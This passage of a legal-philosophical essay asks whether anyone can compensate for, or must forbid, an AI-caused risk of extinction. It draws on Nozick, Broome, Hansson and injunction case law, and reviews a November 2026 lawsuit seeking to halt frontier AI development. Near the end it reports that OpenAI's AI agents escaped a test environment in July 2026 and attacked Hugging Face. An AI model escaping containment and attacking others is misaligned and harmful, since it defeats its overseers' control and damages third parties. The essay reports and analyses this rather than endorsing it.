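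| Mandatory insurance | Insurers receive the premiums; surviving victims receive the payouts | Deters only where the same precautions prevent smaller disasters |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors receive the interest; surviving victims receive the payouts | As for insurance |
| Nuclear-style pooling | Surviving victims | As for insurance |
| Trout's fees | The government, which spends much of the money on safety research | Deters directly, if the estimate of the risk is right |

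None of these schemes, as described, compensates everyone exposed to the risk. If a court awarded the $80 billion to the hundred people in the clinical trial, they would get $800 million each, and the other eight billion people who faced the same risk would get nothing. In the abstract of his original paper, Weil mentions putting some of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. Hanson added a note in 2024 that part of the money should go to "a much more diffuse recipient", but he did not say who.

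Trout would return much of the fee money to the industry for safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they found most useful, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. The public might gain more from safer systems than from a small payment, but research that reduces later risks does not compensate anyone for the risk the developer paid to take.

A fee charged in advance could both compensate people for the risk and deter dangerous projects, if the government shared the money equally. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would require a payment of $10 per person, or $80 billion for eight billion people. A risk of one in 1,000 would require $10,000 per person, or $80 trillion. No developer could pay that, so the project would not go ahead, and people would avoid the risk instead of being paid to bear it.

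## If extinction cannot be compensated, must the risk of it be forbidden?

A fee that no developer can pay amounts to a ban. A more direct argument for a ban is that if nobody can compensate the victims of extinction, nobody may risk causing it. This seems to follow from the familiar rule that you may do something if you pay for the damage, since someone who can never pay seems to have no permission. Nozick comes closest to making this argument, although he was not writing about extinction and did not apply it to risks.

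### Why forbid acts that people could pay for?

In the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks why a society should ever prohibit an act if whoever does it compensates the victim in full. One reason he gives for prohibition is that full compensation divides the gains unfairly. Suppose a company would pay up to $5,000 to expose a man to some danger, and he would accept $1,000. Under a rule that requires only full compensation, the company pays him $1,000 and keeps the entire $4,000 gain. If it had needed his agreement, he could have bargained for a share.

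His other main reason is fear. A man who hears that someone broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think that person lucky. But if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do", he would spend the month afraid. The stranger could pay his victim extra for the fear, but nobody would compensate the people who were afraid and escaped attack. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in stopping such acts. He is puzzled that people fear an event when they know the money will make up for it, and suggests that they fear the injury even when they would welcome the injury and payment together.

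A developer that paid everyone in advance could include compensation for their fear. Nozick considers a similar offer, from someone who announces an attack and promises to pay everyone the announcement frightens. He thinks this would cost more than almost anyone could afford, and that people would still worry about announcements they had not heard. People under such a rule for AI would likewise have to worry about laboratories that had told them nothing.

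Nozick briefly discusses injuries that no payment can make up for, then sets the issue aside. He argues that if a rule allows acts on condition of compensation, nobody could meet that condition for acts that cause such injuries, so "in effect they would be unallowed". This follows only if nothing besides compensation can make an act permissible, but Nozick thinks consent can. His argument also concerns acts that are certain to injure someone, so an act that will probably injure nobody needs a separate argument.

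### Three policies for risky acts

Nozick found risk much harder to deal with than certain harm. If stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, no harm is small enough to ignore, and it is hard to say why a small enough chance of harm should be different. People also don't judge risks by probability alone. A railway might endanger a passer-by as much as a game of Russian roulette played on him with a gun that has enough chambers, but people allow the railway and not the game because they think the railway is worth having.

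He lists three policies that a society could adopt towards a risky act. They work out very differently when the danger is extinction:

| Policy | A factory that may explode | An AI system that may kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit the act and punish it even if no harm follows | The factory never opens | Nobody may build the system |
| Allow it if the actual victims receive compensation | The owner pays the injured and bereaved after a blast | The developer never pays anyone |
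| Allow it if everyone exposed receives compensation | The owner pays every nearby household | The developer pays everyone on Earth beforehand |

The second policy would let a developer go ahead for nothing, since either nobody dies and nobody has a claim, or everybody dies.

Nozick suggests a way to make that policy useful to people who are killed. The law would promise a payment to each victim's estate, and people could sell the right to it while they were alive. If the payment were $10 million and the risk of death one in 1,000, a company that bought many such rights might pay a little under $10,000 for each. But nobody would buy the right to a payment for extinction, because it would fall due only when the buyer, the debtor and the courts no longer existed. The remaining options are to prohibit the risk of extinction or to pay everyone exposed to it. Nozick says that if death cannot be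 compensated, paying everyone exposed to the risk might be the next best alternative, so he does not infer that people must never risk a harm they could not compensate.

Nozick is less comfortable with people who could not afford to pay for the damage they might do. He asks why some people should bear losses for the sake of other people's freedom, but he also thinks a society that banned every such risk would hardly be free. An epileptic, for example, might drive all his life without hitting anyone. As a compromise, Nozick lets the public forbid him to drive if it compensates him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. The public owes nothing to a man it stops from playing Russian roulette on other people, or to a manufacturer who has to give up a very dangerous process but has other ways to earn a living.

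An AI company that could still sell safer products resembles the manufacturer, so under Nozick's principle the public could forbid its most dangerous projects without compensating it. Patients who were hoping for drugs from those projects would get no compensation either, because the principle covers only the people whose actions the public forbids. That seems to be a gap in the principle if the patients would lose more than the company.

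### The argument from roses

Broome agrees that money cannot compensate someone for death, but he denies that this is a reason to reject a project. He imagines a government that uses roses instead of money in the compensation test. Roses cannot make up for any major loss, so many projects would appear to have infinite costs. Perhaps no number of roses would make up for a day of rain, but nobody would infer that a day of sunshine is infinitely valuable. Roses are too weak a measure, and some of the rejected projects would turn out to be improvements if the government measured their effects in money.

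Money is a stronger measure than roses, but it also fails when someone dies. According to Broome, failing the compensation test shows nothing about whether a project is wrong. He finds no justification for assuming that those who gain from a good project must be able to compensate those who lose.

The analogy with roses is convincing about measurement. If a test assigns an infinite cost both to one death and to eight billion, we cannot use it to work out how much worse the second is, let alone whether a small chance of it is worth taking. But money is used here to compensate for a loss as well as to measure it. When roses fail as a payment, the government can pay in money instead, whereas the dead cannot be paid in anything. So the victims go without compensation, however well we measure their loss in years of life or well-being.

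Broome and Nozick also answer different questions, because a project can be an improvement on balance and still violate someone's rights. If a surgeon killed a healthy visitor and used his organs to save five patients, four more people would be alive, but nearly everyone would still call it murder. Broome's argument therefore shows that anyone who wants to forbid a developer from imposing a risk of extinction needs a further reason, such as a right not to be put in that danger, but it does not show that the developer may impose the risk.

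### Cars, vaccines and other deadly things

The impossibility of compensation also seems too broad a reason to forbid a risk, because it would rule out driving. No payment can compensate people killed in traffic either. Traffic kills about 40,000 of the roughly 340 million people in the United States each year, so over a 78-year lifetime an American has nearly a 1 in 100 chance of dying on the road. That is about the same as each person's chance of dying from a 1 per cent risk of extinction.

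Medicine is a slightly weaker example because most patients agree to their treatment. But children who swallow the live polio vaccine can pass the weakened virus to unvaccinated people, who very occasionally get polio from it without having agreed to the risk. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, similarly argues in discussing AI that governments allow aircraft and medicines, even though nobody can predict with certainty what they will do, because people can assess, limit and monitor the risks.

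Defenders of a ban on extinction risks therefore need a relevant difference between those risks and traffic, and one candidate is reciprocity. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risks by other people, but he thinks exposing someone is acceptable if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Vans and ambulances endanger a cyclist, but vans bring her food, and she may one day need an ambulance. Charles Fried, whom Nozick discusses, had earlier suggested that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death because each needs the same freedom.

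AI developers cannot offer Fried's exchange, because hardly anyone else can endanger the whole world in return. They might still meet Hansson's condition. If AI gave everyone cheap medicine and a shorter working week, a system that included some risk could work to each person's advantage, as roads do. It would fail the condition if the gains went mainly to shareholders while everyone bore the danger. Hansson's criterion therefore forbids a risk of extinction only when the people exposed to it do not benefit enough from the arrangement.

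Children pose a difficulty for any such exchange. Nozick points out that a child who dies from risks other people impose never benefits from imposing any. Most children who grow up around cars survive to drive or at least use the roads, so they usually benefit from the arrangement. In an extinction, every child then alive would lose out, and a baby born the month before would have received almost no benefit.

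A different reply, that a road death leaves people and institutions behind, cannot explain why driving is permissible. It matters a great deal to a widow that a court can hear the case, an insurer can pay her, and the police can charge the driver. But people may drive past the hut of a hermit with no relatives on the same terms as past anyone else's house, although no one would be left to collect compensation if they killed him.

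Surviving institutions matter more because they can change the rules. After enough deaths, governments required seat belts and banned drunk driving, and they can order a manufacturer to recall a car whose brakes fail. Permission to drive is therefore always provisional. If a government permitted an AI system that killed everyone, no one would be left to correct the mistake. But a developer that increased its systems' abilities slowly, and stopped when smaller failures appeared, would preserve some chance to learn.

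Extinction differs more clearly from surgery than from driving in whether people can opt out of the risk. A patient can refuse an operation. Someone who hates cars can move to a quiet village, but will still have to cross roads that lorries use. Nobody could escape a risk of extinction by moving. Because people have no private way to avoid such a risk, there is a reason to give them more say over it in public decisions, but it does not follow that the public must decide against taking it.

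The remaining possible reason to forbid any risk of extinction is its scale, which probably explains most people's reaction. Extinction would kill everyone at once and prevent any later generations. But a one-in-a-billion chance that all eight billion people die amounts to eight expected deaths, about as many as traffic causes worldwide every four minutes. Even someone who counted extinction as a thousand times worse than eight billion separate deaths would have no reason to forbid every risk of it, however small the risk or great its benefits. Such a rule could also be self-defeating, since research on dangerous viruses may carry a tiny risk of a global disaster and may help to prevent one.

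The scale of extinction therefore supports a very low limit on the risk rather than a limit of zero. This argument also has little to do with compensation, because extinction would be just as large a disaster if a payment could reach a few of its victims, and the case for a strict limit would be almost unchanged.

### Could enough money replace consent?

Consent can make an act permissible even when compensation cannot. Nozick thinks people may let others do anything to them, unless they owe it to a third party not to. John Locke disagreed, because he thought people have no right to kill themselves and so cannot give anyone else permission to kill them. On Nozick's view, if everyone alive freely accepted a risk of extinction, the only remaining complaints would be on behalf of others, such as past or future generations.

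Not everyone will consent to the risk. Developers might hope that a large enough payment in advance could replace consent, since it would leave people no worse off by their own standards, at least in expectation. Peter Railton, in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985), objects to combining natural rights with compensation in this way. Such rights are supposed to let people decide what happens to their bodies and property. If others may infringe them whenever they pay enough, the owner keeps a certain level of welfare but loses the decision. Nozick was aware of this problem, and says that allowing infringements in exchange for compensation involves using people as means.

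Hayenhjelm draws a related distinction between being no worse off and not minding. Suppose a neighbour takes a woman's car every night without asking, and returns it by morning with a full tank and $50 on the seat. She may well be better off than before and still mind very much, and showing her that she is better off would not answer her objection.

Suppose a developer has offered everyone on Earth $50,000 to accept a risk of extinction, and everyone has agreed except a beekeeper in Slovenia. Whether her refusal should count for much depends partly on her reason for it. She may be bargaining. The lawyers Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed gave the standard example in 1972. A town wants to turn land owned by 1,000 people into a park, and each owner values their plot at $8,000. The 100,000 townspeople would pay $100 each, or $10 million, which is $2 million more than the land is worth to its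 owners. But each owner can hold out for a larger share of that $2 million, and the park may never open. If the beekeeper would accept $50,000 but is asking for $60 million, then overriding her takes away only her chance to profit from her veto.

The beekeeper may instead have no price, because above a certain level of risk no sum is enough for her. Paying her and going ahead would then not even compensate her. Or she may admit that $50,000 would more than make up for the danger, and still refuse because she does not want a company to gamble with her life and her village. This is the hardest case for anyone who thinks money can replace consent, because the payment satisfies Nozick's condition, judged in advance, even though she has not agreed to anything.

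If the beekeeper's refusal settles the matter, one person can deny a cure to millions of sick people who accepted the risk, and someone could block almost any other risky project in the same way. Landowners do not have that power, because a government that needs land for a road can buy it compulsorily at the market price. But that decision belongs to a public authority, which has to follow a legal procedure and show a public purpose. A honey company that wanted the beekeeper's orchard would have to meet her price or leave her alone, and it would be strange to give an AI company more power over her life than that.

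The law already lets companies endanger people who have not agreed to the risk. A power station with a permit puts smoke into the air, and some of the people who breathe it die earlier. The public decision to permit the power station overrides their objections, and the people it affects can vote to change the law. Payment alone would not override those objections, even if it makes the decision fairer. Public decisions are more limited when the risk is global, because many of the people at risk cannot vote on it. A beekeeper in Slovenia has no vote in California, and about a quarter of the people on Earth are children under 15, who can neither vote nor give valid consent.

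### How courts treat harm that money cannot repair

Calabresi and Melamed used the park in an article about how the law protects what people are entitled to. Under what they called a property rule, anyone who wants something has to buy it at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, they can take or destroy it and then pay a price a court sets. A few entitlements are inalienable, so the owner cannot sell them even to a willing buyer. For example, people cannot sell themselves into slavery.

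Road accidents come under a liability rule largely because drivers cannot negotiate in advance with everyone they might hit. Nor could the developer of a project that risks extinction bargain with eight billion people. But a liability rule works only if someone collects compensation afterwards, and after extinction no one would be left to collect it. A property rule would in practice forbid the project, because a single refusal would stop it. The law could also make protection from a high risk of extinction inalienable, in which case a sale would be void even if everyone agreed to it.

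Courts in the United States usually enforce property rules with injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something. Under the traditional irreparable-injury rule, a judge should grant an injunction only if money would not be an adequate remedy. *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970) shows what can happen when money is adequate. Neighbours complained of dirt and vibration from a cement plant near Albany, New York. The plant had cost $45 million and employed more than 300 people, while the permanent damage to the neighbours' property came to $185,000. The court let the plant stay open if the company paid the neighbours that sum, which replaced the property rule protecting them with a liability rule.

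Extinction is clearly an irreparable injury, but that alone does not entitle anyone to an injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs seeking a permanent injunction in federal court must also show that the balance of hardships and the public interest are on their side. The legal scholar Douglas Laycock argued in *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* (1991) that judges hardly ever refuse an injunction merely because money would be an adequate remedy, and that other considerations decide the cases. As Nozick would expect, judges do not ordinarily let a defendant go ahead and pay when money cannot repair the harm. But they still weigh what would be lost by stopping the defendant, as Broome's argument suggests they should.

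Judges also ask how likely the harm is. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about whales and the US Navy's sonar, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who wants an order before trial must show that irreparable injury is likely, not just possible. It also held that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any harm to the plaintiffs' interest in the whales. Read literally, the first holding gives people less protection from a 1 per cent chance of extinction than from a 60 per cent chance of losing a historic building. AI companies could readily cite the second in their defence if the government thought their work vital to national security.

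In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. An appeals court agreed in 2010 and held that a speculative fear of future harm did not give anyone standing to sue. Damages would have been useless if the fear had come true, but the case ended before the courts had to consider that.

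### The lawsuit of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026). In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups say the companies themselves put "intolerably high odds" on extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. They cite an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25 per cent chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly", though that phrase can cover many outcomes besides extinction. They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry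 may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

That warning would help to show that damages are an inadequate remedy, and the groups do not ask for any. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the two orders they want. One would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had when the groups filed the complaint. The other would bar them from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable ones. Neither order would require a company to withdraw its existing products.

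The groups could not have asked for damages anyway, because California's Unfair Competition Law allows private plaintiffs to seek only an injunction or the return of their money. They also have to show that the practice they object to has cost them money or property. EconoTimes reports that Irreplaceable Education Fund says it moved resources from other work to deal with AI risks. The California Supreme Court held in 2023, in a case about a health insurer, that costs of this kind can be enough. The groups may therefore be able to sue because of a small loss that money could easily repair.

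The groups have to prove that the companies' conduct is unlawful or unfair, whether or not anyone could compensate the victims of extinction. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers or that can escape their developers' control. The groups also call the conduct a public nuisance, a wrong against the whole community. This is close to Nozick's idea of an act that harms the public by frightening people it does not otherwise affect.

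Hetzscholdt is increasingly persuaded by the evidence that companies have trouble controlling their systems, but thinks the injunction will be much harder to justify. A technology can be shown to be dangerous without the law allowing a court to suspend a whole field of development. He also thinks the complaint treats incomplete understanding of AI systems too much like an inability to control them.

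Even a victory would not give everyone at risk a right to refuse the risk. When neighbours win an injunction against a factory, the people it harms decide whether to give up the injunction for a price. Here, the four groups could settle before judgment, perhaps in return for outside safety audits, and the companies could resume development without asking the beekeeper in Slovenia. She has not appointed the groups to act for her, though they may represent her interests well.

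In a separate case, California is seeking both money and a court order over harm that has already happened. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. A court can fine OpenAI for it and order the company to be more careful, because both the company and the court still exist.

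According to Bot Mutiny, no court had ruled on the nonprofits' suit by November 13, and none of the companies had filed a response. A motion by Florida's attorney general to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight was also pending. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report in which an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had additional safeguards in place.
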